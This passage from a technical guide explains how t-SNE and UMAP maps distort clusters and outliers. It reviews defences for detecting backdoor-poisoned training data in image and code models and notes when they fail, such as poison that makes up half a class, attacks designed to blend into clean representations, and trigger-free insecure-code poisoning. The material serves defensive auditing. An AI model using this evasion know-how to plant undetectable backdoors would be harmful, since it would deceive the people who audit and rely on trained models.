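Suppose the same constant C is added to every squared distance. Each exponential in the t-SNE affinity becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities and the widths that match the perplexity don't change. t-SNE therefore minimises the same sum and produces the same maps.

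The silhouette score, however, changes. Take two clusters in which the squared distance between points is 1 within a cluster and 4 between clusters. The distances are 1 and 2, so every point scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20, and the score drops to about 0.015. The clusters are now barely separated, but the t-SNE map looks the same.

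An easy way to construct such data is to give each point an extra axis of its own and move it √50 along that axis. Any two points then differ by √50 on each of two axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Independent noise spread over thousands of coordinates also adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) turned this observation into a general theorem in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, and any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with a silhouette score ε times as large for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps at every perplexity. For two clusters of equal size, the map can have a perfect score of 1 while the data's score is arbitrarily close to zero.

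The theorem concerns how strong a cluster is. The weaker dataset keeps the same order of distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours, and in that sense the groups are still there. A second theorem shows that any map t-SNE can produce, however clustered, can also come from points that are almost equally far from one another. The researchers produced strikingly different maps from 200 points whose squared distances differed by no more than about 1%. They had to design those differences, though, so the demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary data would mislead an auditor in this way.

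Many analysts run PCA first, which breaks the exact cancellation but doesn't always remove the problem. In an experiment with 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps after PCA.

This matters for backdoors because clean and poisoned classes often differed only slightly in silhouette score in Chen and colleagues' tests, and an auditor can't read such a small gap from a t-SNE map. The score has to be computed from the vectors themselves, because map positions would give it the same distortion. But ignoring a constant can also be useful. If noise obscures a real group, its silhouette score will be low, but t-SNE may still show the group.

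A map can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, points are closer to the centre than to one another. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same cluster are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the cluster's centre. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and accounted for much of their affinity.

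The effect also appeared in representations of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, where adding 220 such points could halve the map's silhouette score. These points were vectors placed by hand. An attacker would need real texts or images that the model represents in the right place, which is harder.

### Rare faults and distant points

An isolated faulty example usually doesn't stand out on a t-SNE map, even if it lies far from everything else in the model's representations. t-SNE scales each point's affinities to add up to 1, so a remote example has as much total affinity as any other, assigned mostly to the points nearest it. Its share of the combined affinities is therefore at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of points. If the map placed it very far away, its share there would fall almost to zero, so t-SNE pulls it closer to the other points.

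Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points on a map. They measured this separation as the width of the widest empty strip between the outlier and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). For large datasets, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 on a final t-SNE map, however large it is in the original data. In their experiments, the ratio on the map seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points.

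They also tried real data, in which the rare cases were fraudulent financial transactions. From a collection of 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, they plotted 5,050, including 50 frauds. Each transaction was described by 30 numbers. PCA mostly kept the frauds separate from ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together.

The evidence on UMAP is weaker, because Bergam and colleagues proved nothing about it and call their experiments preliminary. UMAP drew similar maps for a real single-cell dataset and an altered version with much weaker clusters, though the clusters changed position. It was also unstable on nearly equidistant points, but adding a single point at the centre disrupted its map less than it disrupted t-SNE's. UMAP's formula is another reason to be cautious about outliers, because it always gives the link between a point and its nearest neighbour a weight of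 exp(0) = 1, however far apart they are. UMAP therefore pulls a remote example towards its nearest neighbour as strongly as it pulls any other pair together.

t-SNE preserves small groups better than single points. Suppose a class of 1,000 images contains some nearly identical faulty ones, the good images are all about equally far from them, and the perplexity is 30. With 20 faulty images, each has 19 close neighbours. That is fewer than 30, so t-SNE widens σᵢ until the good images get about 6% of the affinity. This share is small enough that the group should stay together on the map. With three faulty images, about a third of each one's affinity goes to good images, and with only one, all of it does.

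An auditor looking for rare faults should therefore treat an island on the map as a lead, but should not take a map without islands as evidence that the data are clean. To find isolated examples, it is better to rank all points by their distance to, say, their tenth nearest neighbour in the original or PCA-reduced vectors. PCA plots are also worth drawing, but they helped with the frauds because the frauds were extreme in directions that PCA kept, and other faults may not be.

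### Where a map breaks

Standard t-SNE positions only the points it was given and has no rule for placing a new one. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) supply such a rule, called LOO-map (for "leave one out"). They hold a finished map fixed, add one new input, and find the position with the lowest loss. Repeating this for every possible input turns the map into a function from the original space to the plane. This function has two kinds of sudden jumps.

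In one kind of jump, an input that changes gradually from a typical dog into a typical cat stays among the dogs on the map for a while and then leaps to the cats. Borderline examples therefore look like firm members of one cluster, and Liu and colleagues call the jump overconfidence-inducing. Similarly, De Bodt and colleagues note that on maps of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two.

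The other kind, called fracture-inducing, breaks up a region that is continuous in the data. It appears mainly when the perplexity is too low, and splits a single cluster into small clumps. This causes false alarms in an audit, because each clump looks like a subgroup that needs an explanation.

Liu and colleagues provide a score per point for each problem. The perturbation score measures how far a point's map position moves when its input vector changes moderately, and it is high for points near a jump between clusters. The singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes, and it is high where the map fractures. The user can choose a perplexity by raising it until the singularity scores stop falling steeply.

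The researchers also tested the perturbation score in a setting close to an audit, by mixing foreign images into CIFAR-10. The t-SNE map placed the foreign images in the CIFAR-10 clusters. The perturbation score separated them from the CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning a randomly chosen foreign image scored higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image three times out of four. This is better than guessing, but it would give an auditor many false alarms. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half the foreign images would also flag about 17% of the CIFAR-10 images.

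Other tools detect different distortions. Sankaran and colleagues' software package draws an ellipse at each point to show how much the map has stretched or squeezed distances in each direction. It also flags neighbourhoods that the map has split. In the example of two clusters with different spreads, the ellipses were smaller in the wide cluster, correctly showing that the map had compressed it more.

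When an expected cluster is missing from a t-SNE or UMAP map, the cause may be the neighbour graph from which the map is drawn. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) check this graph before the map is drawn. For each point, they compute the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label, and the share of points with that label that it links to. No map can be expected to separate labels that the graph mixes, but if the graph separates them and the map doesn't, the drawing step caused the problem. The labels can also come from an earlier clustering, so an auditor could run this check on a suspicious cluster found by k-means.

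### How many neighbours survive

t-SNE and UMAP sacrifice other information to preserve neighbours, but even neighbours can't always be preserved in a few dimensions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat the data as a graph with links between neighbours. They require linked points to be within some distance of each other and unlinked points to be beyond a chosen multiple of that distance. For nearly all graphs, the number of dimensions this requires grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points. Graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours need almost as many dimensions, and clear clusters don't generally remove the problem.

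A flat map has only two dimensions, so it must misplace some neighbours in large datasets of these kinds. But the result holds for typical graphs, and the neighbour graph of a trained model's activations may not be typical. For example, if the activations varied along only two directions, a flat map could preserve them well.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how well two-dimensional maps preserve neighbours in several datasets of gene activity in individual cells. For each cell, they compared the 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with the 30 nearest on the map, using Jaccard distance, which is 0 when the two lists match and 1 when they share nothing. The average distances were consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

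The map also distorted larger-scale relationships. Rankings of cell types by their distance from one another had a correlation of at most 0.4 between the map and the data. For groups of cells that were equally far apart in the data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold on the map. Predicting a cell's type from its 50 nearest neighbours worked less well on the map than in higher-dimensional versions of the data.

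Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances as well as it could. By their measures of distances within and between cell types, the elephant was about as faithful as the t-SNE and UMAP maps. So the overall shape of a map is poor evidence about the data.

Gene measurements are noisy, and even PCA with 50 dimensions lost many of the original neighbours, so some of the lost ones may have been neighbours only by chance. But the maps did no better when compared with the PCA-reduced data, in which much of the noise should already be gone. The average Jaccard distance there was above 0.8, which means at most about 10 shared neighbours out of 30. Neural activations may also behave differently from cell data.

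### What maps are good for

Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that if the data consist of round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE shows them as separate clusters. A large, distinct group of poisoned examples should therefore appear on the map. It is harder to infer the reverse, that a separate cluster on the map is a distinct group in the data.

In their review, De Bodt and colleagues defend maps as a way to notice things that nobody thought to look for. Their own maps of scientific abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers. They add that odd shapes can expose processing errors, such as a long thin strand caused by leaving the sample numbers in the data. They also point out that critics are harder on maps than on clustering, although clustering involves subjective choices too and arguably distorts more, since it reduces each example to a group label.

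Chari and Pachter object that an analyst who can't tell which features of a map are real ends up exploring the method and the data at the same time, and will tend to keep whichever settings produce the expected picture. There is less to disagree about in an audit, where the analyst can check each lead from a map against the examples. A false lead wastes some inspection time, but missing a fault is worse, so a map should never be the only way to search for faults.

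Many people use t-SNE and UMAP maps for tasks the methods can't support. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that use dimensionality reduction in tools for visual data analysis. They sorted the uses into seven tasks and drew on earlier experiments and user studies to rate how well t-SNE and UMAP suit each one.

| Task | Suitable for t-SNE and UMAP? | Example in an audit |
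|---|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | Yes | Seeing which images surround a suspect |
| Finding outliers | Yes | Spotting a "cat" among the dogs |
| Finding clusters | Yes | Noticing an island within one class |
| Comparing distances between points | No | Judging how unusual one example is |
| Judging how well classes separate | No | Deciding whether the model confuses two classes |
| Comparing distances between clusters | No | Asking which class a strange group resembles |
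| Comparing the density of clusters | No | Recognising copies by how tightly they group |

The rating for outliers seems to contradict Bergam and colleagues, who conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting them. Part of the conflict arises because the two papers use "outlier" differently. Jeon and colleagues include points whose class membership is doubtful, which analysts look for when they check labels. A dog labeled as something else can sit among the other dogs and still be easy to see, because its point has a different colour. The theorem and the fraud data concern examples that are far from everything else, and for those an auditor should follow Bergam and colleagues.

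In de Bodt and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four datasets, t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and a method designed to preserve distances did best on overall distances. This ranking shows only that t-SNE kept more neighbours than the other five methods, so it is compatible with the losses that Chari and Pachter measured.

Of the papers in Jeon and colleagues' review, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. The researchers then interviewed 12 people who regularly use these methods and eight experts who study them. They concluded that misuse comes mainly from limited knowledge of the methods and that published warnings have done little to help. Some of the users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". People also read too much into plots made with other methods. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction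 in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often, and that they use such plots to confirm conclusions as well as to explore.

De Bodt and colleagues' advice on drawing maps applies to audits with small changes. An auditor should draw several maps, using different methods and different perplexities or numbers of neighbours, and be wary of an island that appears at only one setting. Colouring the points by label, data source or collection date often explains an island quickly. Large groups can cover small ones, so the auditor should plot the points in random order or plot the smallest groups last. Axis ticks are best left off because readers may use them to measure distances that have no meaning.

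An island on the map also doesn't confirm a cluster that an algorithm has already found. Chari and Pachter note that common software packages use the same neighbour graph for both the clustering and the map. Agreement between the two then shows only that they share an input. Better evidence comes from the original vectors, starting with the nearest neighbours of a few cluster members, and from the general tests for any suspicious cluster.

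### Clustering in five to ten dimensions

De Bodt and colleagues advise against computing clusters on a two-dimensional map. Yang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and recovered the original classes, but they could check the result against the true labels, which an auditor doesn't have.

A compromise is to reduce the vectors to between five and ten dimensions with UMAP, then cluster them with a density-based method such as HDBSCAN. This is attractive because HDBSCAN is slow in thousands of dimensions, and distances there differ little from one another. The extra dimensions also relieve some of the crowding, since up to 11 points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, compared with three on a plane. De Bodt and colleagues call the clustering results so far promising, but they want more benchmarks and theory before anyone relies on the approach.

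The extra dimensions don't undo the distortions that arise before UMAP places any points, because the neighbour graph is the same whether the output has two dimensions or ten. A remote example still has a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour, and the weak repulsion still makes nearly all links equally tight. UMAP also evens out the differences in density that HDBSCAN uses to find clusters, so a small, dense group of faulty examples could become harder to distinguish.

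For an audit, clustering on PCA-reduced vectors is the safer default, and clustering after UMAP reduction to five to ten dimensions can serve as a second search. If a group appears only in the UMAP version, the auditor can compute its silhouette score and its members' nearest neighbours in the original vectors before reading its examples. A low silhouette score alone shouldn't rule the group out, because noise can lower a real group's score. But if the members are mostly not each other's neighbours, UMAP probably created the group.

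## Finding poisoned examples

Clustering is better suited to finding backdoors than most other faults, because training tends to separate the poisoned examples from the rest of their class. Several methods can detect this separation. They differ in the statistic they compute and in what the auditor has to supply, such as an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned or a small set of verified examples.

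### Why a backdoor splits its class

In the stop-sign example, Chen and colleagues expect a wide gap between the doctored pictures and the genuine speed-limit signs, because the network still has to distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs. The doctored pictures should therefore lie near the genuine stop signs. Gaps due to natural variety within a class should be smaller, since training never requires the network to distinguish one speed-limit sign from another.

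They tried this on MNIST by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and adding poison made from 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits grouped near the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s separated much less from one another. But natural subgroups don't always stay so close, as Yang and colleagues found with their merged classes.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives a second reason for the split. The trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, so training strengthens the features that respond to the trigger. Adding doctored images of cars to the cat class of CIFAR-10 raised the largest singular value of the class's representations, which reflects their spread along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same analysis failed to detect the poison in the raw pixels.

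### Activation Clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, Activation Clustering, applies the first steps of the audit to a network trained on the untrusted data. For each class, the auditor reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions with ICA, then splits the class into two clusters with k-means.

In the experiments, ICA worked better than PCA, and six or fourteen dimensions gave about the same results as ten. Of the four clustering methods tested, including Gaussian mixtures, k-means did best on speed and accuracy.

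On MNIST, with 10% poison in each class, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and sound. The same steps applied to raw pixels got only 58.6% right. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a method that flagged nothing would have scored about 90%. The F1 score is more informative:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only when precision and recall are both high. Activation Clustering had an F1 score of 99.96%, against 15.8% for raw pixels.

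The method also made no errors on traffic signs, with 15% or 33% poison, or on movie reviews where the trigger was a made-up signature. It was at least 99.9% accurate on the merged digits. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small, the triggers were simple, and the poison made up about a tenth of the class or more.

### Three tests of a cluster

Since sound classes also split in two, Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the clusters. The most reliable is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and let the new network classify the removed examples. The auditor then computes

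(number given their recorded label) / (number given the most common other label).

A ratio below 1 suggests that the cluster is poisoned. When the researchers removed the poisoned cluster from the class of zeros, the new network labelled 90% of the removed images correctly and 1% as zeros, which gives a ratio of about 0.01. Across ten classes, the ratio was between 0 and 0.13 for poisoned clusters and between 3.5 and 316 for clean ones. The auditor can also use the most common other label to identify where the poison came from. The drawback is that this method requires another training run.

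Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes much less computation. More than 99% of the poison ended up in a different cluster from the clean examples, so a class with 15% poison usually split into clusters of 15% and 85%. An auditor who believes that an attacker could have supplied at most a fifth of a class can treat any cluster below that share as suspicious. The silhouette score also takes little computation, and the researchers suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

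The two tests that don't require retraining, silhouette score and relative cluster size, could both miss the poison in the warning-sign class. The class's silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poison. Its clusters split 29 to 71, nearly the same as the 30 to 70 split in two clean digit classes. Retraining clearly exposed the poison, because the new network labeled 99% of the removed images as their source class and 1% as "warning".

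### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method does not split the class. It ranks the examples by how far they lie from the class mean along a single direction. Let h(xᵢ) be the representation of example i, h̄ the mean over its class, and v the first PCA direction of that class. The outlier score is

τᵢ = ((h(xᵢ) − h̄) · v)².

The auditor sets an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned examples, removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains the network.

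In the earlier class of six signs, squaring the positions on the first PCA axis gives scores of 8.4, 5.3, 4.8 and 2.3 for the genuine signs A to D, and 16.8 and 24.0 for the doctored signs E and F. With ε = 2, the auditor removes three examples: E, F and the genuine sign A. On real data with a bound of 500 and ten classes, the method removes 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of which are clean.

The direction v tends to point towards the poison because a separate group adds variance. If a share f of the class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the two groups' means, the covariance of the whole class is

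Σ = (1 − f)Σ_sound + fΣ_poison + f(1 − f)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds f(1 − f)|Δ|² to the variance along the line between the means. If 10% of the examples are poisoned and the means are 10 units apart, it adds 9. If the class's variance in every other direction is much smaller than this added variance, the first PCA direction lies close to the line between the means.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

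|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/f.

If the means of the sound and poisoned examples are far enough apart, some cut-off along v leaves less than a share f of the sound examples above it and less than a share f of the poisoned examples below it. The condition requires a distance of 7.7σ for 10% poison, 11σ for 5% and 24σ for 1%. This distance grows with 1/√f, as it does for k-means. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant.

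Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In most of the reported attacks, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after removal. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, yet the retrained network gave the target label to only 2.0% of images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method also removed all the poisoned images from a merged class of cats and dogs.

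### SCAn

Activation Clustering and spectral signatures examine each class on its own. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, also use what the other classes reveal about normal variation. Their method, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), treats a representation r as a sum,

r = μ + e,

where μ is the identity of the class and e is the variation within it. In face recognition, μ captures what distinguishes one person from another, and e covers things like pose and expression. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class. As the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) explains, variation learned from one class then carries over to the others, because people smile in similar ways whoever they are.

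The auditor uses a small set of verified clean examples to estimate how identities differ between classes and how examples vary within a class. SCAn then fits two descriptions to each class in the training data, one with a single identity and one with two identities, μ₁ and μ₂, with the same variation around each.

To fit the second description, SCAn assigns the examples to two groups at random and estimates both identities. It then computes the direction that best separates them,

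v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where S is the covariance of the variation within a class. Each example moves to the group on its side of the boundary, and the steps repeat until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how probable the observed representations are under each description. If two identities fit significantly better than one, SCAn reports the class as contaminated.

This addresses a weakness of k-means, which cannot detect when a class is a single group. The factor S⁻¹ also gives little weight to directions in which every class varies a lot, so a split by lighting or pose should cause fewer false alarms. However, the auditor needs clean data, and Tang and colleagues tried sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, which would be 500 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The assumption that all classes vary in the same way also seems more natural for faces or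 road signs than for a dataset with classes as different as dogs and ships.

### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures fail when clean examples vary more in some other direction than the poison makes the data vary in its own, because the first PCA direction then has little to do with the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that this was common in real data and built their method, *SPECTRE*, to correct it.

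SPECTRE first uses PCA to reduce the target class's representations to k dimensions. It then whitens the whole class with the robust (outlier-resistant) estimates described earlier. The reduction is necessary because a robust estimate needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, but each class had only 5,000 images.

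After whitening, the sound examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so poison appears as extra variance. SPECTRE scores each example by a weighted average of its squared coordinates. If λ is the variance of the whole class in one direction and λ_max is the largest variance in any direction, the weight is

exp(α(λ − 1) / (λ_max − 1)).

Setting α = 0 weights every direction equally, while a very large α counts only the most stretched direction, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the most stretched direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1. In one test with 500 poisoned images, equal weights left 3 of them in the data, using only the most stretched direction left 118, and α = 4 left none.

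No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, SPECTRE missed all the poison in at least one case. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the method for many values of k. Each time, they remove the suspects, whiten the whole class again using statistics from only the remaining examples, and compute the average score. If the suspects were poisoned, they now lie far out and raise the average, so the k with the highest average is chosen. Choosing k this way removed at least 87% of the poison in every attack and 98% on average. The same calculation, applied to every class, also identified the target class in all the experiments where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

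The following table shows how often a one-pixel trigger still worked after each defence and retraining. The target class had 5,000 sound images.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | K-means, two clusters | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

Spectral signatures and k-means made the backdoor stronger when there were 125 poisoned images, because they removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had removed nearly all the poisoned images in most of their own tests with 250 poisoned images, so success probably depends on details such as the classes, the trigger and the layer.

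The comparison also puts clustering at some disadvantage. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster the clustering defence should use, but then randomly removed from it only 1.5 times as many images as there were poisoned ones. If the cluster was large and mixed, many of the poisoned images would have remained.

Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from the robust estimate. With 125 poisoned images and the same one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 124 of them. It removed 51 when the researchers used the ordinary covariance, and none when they skipped whitening. In three tests with 62 poisoned images whose labels looked correct, SPECTRE found all 62 each time, while spectral signatures found none and k-means found two to five.

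### When half the class is poison

Activation Clustering treats the smaller cluster as suspicious, which stops making sense when an attacker supplies half the examples in a class. Tamang (2026) shows in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* how easily this can happen in a standard test.

Suppose a class makes up a share q of the training set. An attacker then takes examples from other classes, amounting to a share p of the whole set, and gives them that class's label. The class now makes up p + q of the set, so the share of poison in it is

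p / (p + q).

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so each makes up q = 10% of the training set. With p = 10%, the target class contains 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, so 50% of it is poisoned. The poisoned share is 33% with p = 5% and 9% with p = 1%.

Tamang's version of Activation Clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Without such a limit, the method would flag part of every clean class. The table gives the averages over five training runs. The X-ray dataset has two classes, and the target class made up 26% of the dataset before the attack.

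| Dataset and poisoning rate p | Poison in target class | Backdoor success | Recall of clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

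At the 10% rate on CIFAR-10, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The 35% limit probably caused this. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the poisoned images before the limit suppressed the result, and so calls this explanation consistent with the data but unconfirmed.

If the clusters do separate poisoned examples from clean ones, the method still misses the poison once p/(p + q) exceeds 0.35, or equivalently, once p exceeds about 0.54q. For CIFAR-10 this is a poisoning rate of 5.4%, just above the rate at which recall was 96%. For a dataset with 100 equal classes, it is only 0.54%. A low overall poisoning rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the poison is a minority in its class.

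Raising the limit isn't a good fix because clean classes often split close to half and half, so more of them would be flagged. The 35% limit is already high enough to flag the two clean digit classes that split 30 to 70 in Chen and colleagues' tests. In Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, which differed only in their random seed, clustering flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three.

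Spectral signatures have no such limit, yet their performance also dropped almost to chance. Tamang gives no reason, but the scoring formula may explain it. If the centres of the clean and poisoned examples are a distance d apart and a share f of the class is poisoned, the class mean lies f × d from the clean centre and (1 − f) × d from the poisoned one. The score squares these distances. At 9% poison, the poisoned centre scores about 100 times as high as the clean one. At 33% it scores four times as high, and at 50% the scores are equal. The AUROC in the table also falls as the share of poison rises. Tran and colleagues' theorem also requires that share to be below one half.

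Tamang proposed averaging the two methods' results. On the X-rays, this raised the AUROC to at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, it could not help, because clustering contributed nothing and the average ranked the images exactly as spectral signatures did.

Flagging only the examples on which both methods agree can miss many poisoned ones. In one X-ray run, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, while the agreement rule found only 145. The rule can flag at most the top tenth of each class by spectral score, which is 145 of the 1,449 images in the target class.

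### Code and language models

Poisoned examples are harder to find in text and code than in small images. Code varies so much that what separates poisoned examples from clean ones may not lie along a single direction, so researchers who apply spectral signatures to code usually score examples on the first ten PCA directions together.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether this is a good choice. They trained models to describe Python functions, using poisoned data that taught them to give one false description whenever a trigger appeared. They tried three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and without a defence, all nine backdoors worked every time. For each backdoor, they compared 28 settings of the defence, which varied the number of directions, the model that supplied the representations, and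 the share of the data removed.

Le and colleagues judged the usual setting suboptimal in six of the nine cases. In the most striking case, a trigger with some random variation at the 5% rate, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after the usual defence but only 4.3% of the time after the best one. To identify the best setting, they had to retrain the model after each defence and test the backdoor, which an auditor can't do without knowing the trigger.

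The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. At the 1% rate, backdoors worked 11% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions, and 98% when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty. At the 10% rate, the backdoor with the randomly varying trigger still worked 99% of the time under the best setting.

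They also tested a newer language model for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at the 1% rate. Using 50 directions instead of ten reduced the backdoor's success from 25% to 12.5% for one trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but a third trigger still worked every time.

Recall poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31 over all settings, and close to zero at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. One reason may be that a small amount of poison is enough to create a backdoor. If a defence finds 90% of the poison at a 10% rate, about 1% of the data is still poisoned, and in these experiments a 1% rate produced a backdoor that always worked.

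Le and colleagues recommend measuring the share of the remaining data that is clean, which had a correlation of 0.76. An auditor can't compute either measure on real data without knowing which examples are poisoned. It is also unclear why the two measures differ so much at a single poisoning rate, where both depend almost entirely on how many poisoned examples remain.

Detection is even worse when there is no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tested this case on three models, each trained on about 1,200 examples, with up to 20% of them poisoned. The poisoned examples paired ordinary requests with working but insecure code. The best F1 scores, both at the 20% rate, were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for Activation Clustering. On clean data, one version of Activation Clustering flagged 61% of the examples as poisoned.

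Semgrep, which searches source code for known insecure patterns without using the model, did better. Its F1 score was 0.40 at 5% poison and 0.70 at 20%. At 5%, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. The dataset was small and the models were modest by current standards, so the exact scores may not carry over to larger datasets and models. The result still makes sense, because insecure code is visible in the text, but without a trigger nothing forces the model to represent it separately. An auditor of code data should run such a tool before clustering.

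Poisoning rates of 5% to 20% also make detection easier for the defences, since a handful of poisoned documents would make up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus.

### Newer defences

An attacker can design poison that does not separate from clean data in the model's representations, and these methods then find almost none of it. *SAGE* includes several such cases in its tests of four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned 500 images without changing any labels. The table shows how often the backdoors worked after each defence, and how accurate the retrained networks were on ordinary images.

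| Defence | Backdoor success, Narcissus attack | Backdoor success, three other attacks | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90–94% | 95% |
| Activation Clustering | 4% | 89–94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 56–90% | 90–94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 57–81% | 91–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7–10% | 46–55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27–46% | 93–95% |

Activation Clustering stopped the Narcissus attack and had almost no effect on the other three. SPECTRE, which had removed every backdoor in its own tests, barely weakened one attack and left two others working more than half the time. Confusion Training trains a network on the suspect data mixed with deliberately mislabeled clean examples, so that the network can fit the poisoned examples but not the rest of the suspect data. It did about as well as SPECTRE.

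FLARE, Hou and colleagues' method of combining all the hidden layers, stopped all four attacks, but it removed so much clean data that the retrained networks misclassified about half of the ordinary images. SAGE offered the best balance, though unlike the others it had the advantage of starting with a few verified examples. With SAGE, the backdoors still worked between 13% and 46% of the time.

*SAGE* also shows that a low attack success rate doesn't mean a defence has found the poisons. One of the defences it tested, EPIC, clusters examples by their gradients and drops isolated ones during training. Against one attack without a trigger, EPIC reduced the success rate from 95% to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images and found only 60 of the 500 poisons. Discarding the same number at random would have found about 200. Nearest-neighbour voting, a method better known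 for finding wrong labels, discarded only 225 images and found 39 of the poisons.

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* clusters the data without using representations, grouping examples instead by how they affect training. Two groups are incompatible if training on one does not improve the network's performance on the other, and the paper found this to be true of poisoned and clean images. On CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, the defence reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2% on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the traffic signs.

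## Finding mislabeled examples

Accidental label errors usually don't form their own cluster, so an auditor looks for them by comparing each example's label with its neighbours' labels. The neighbour vote flags an example when most of its nearest neighbours have a different label.

### The neighbour vote

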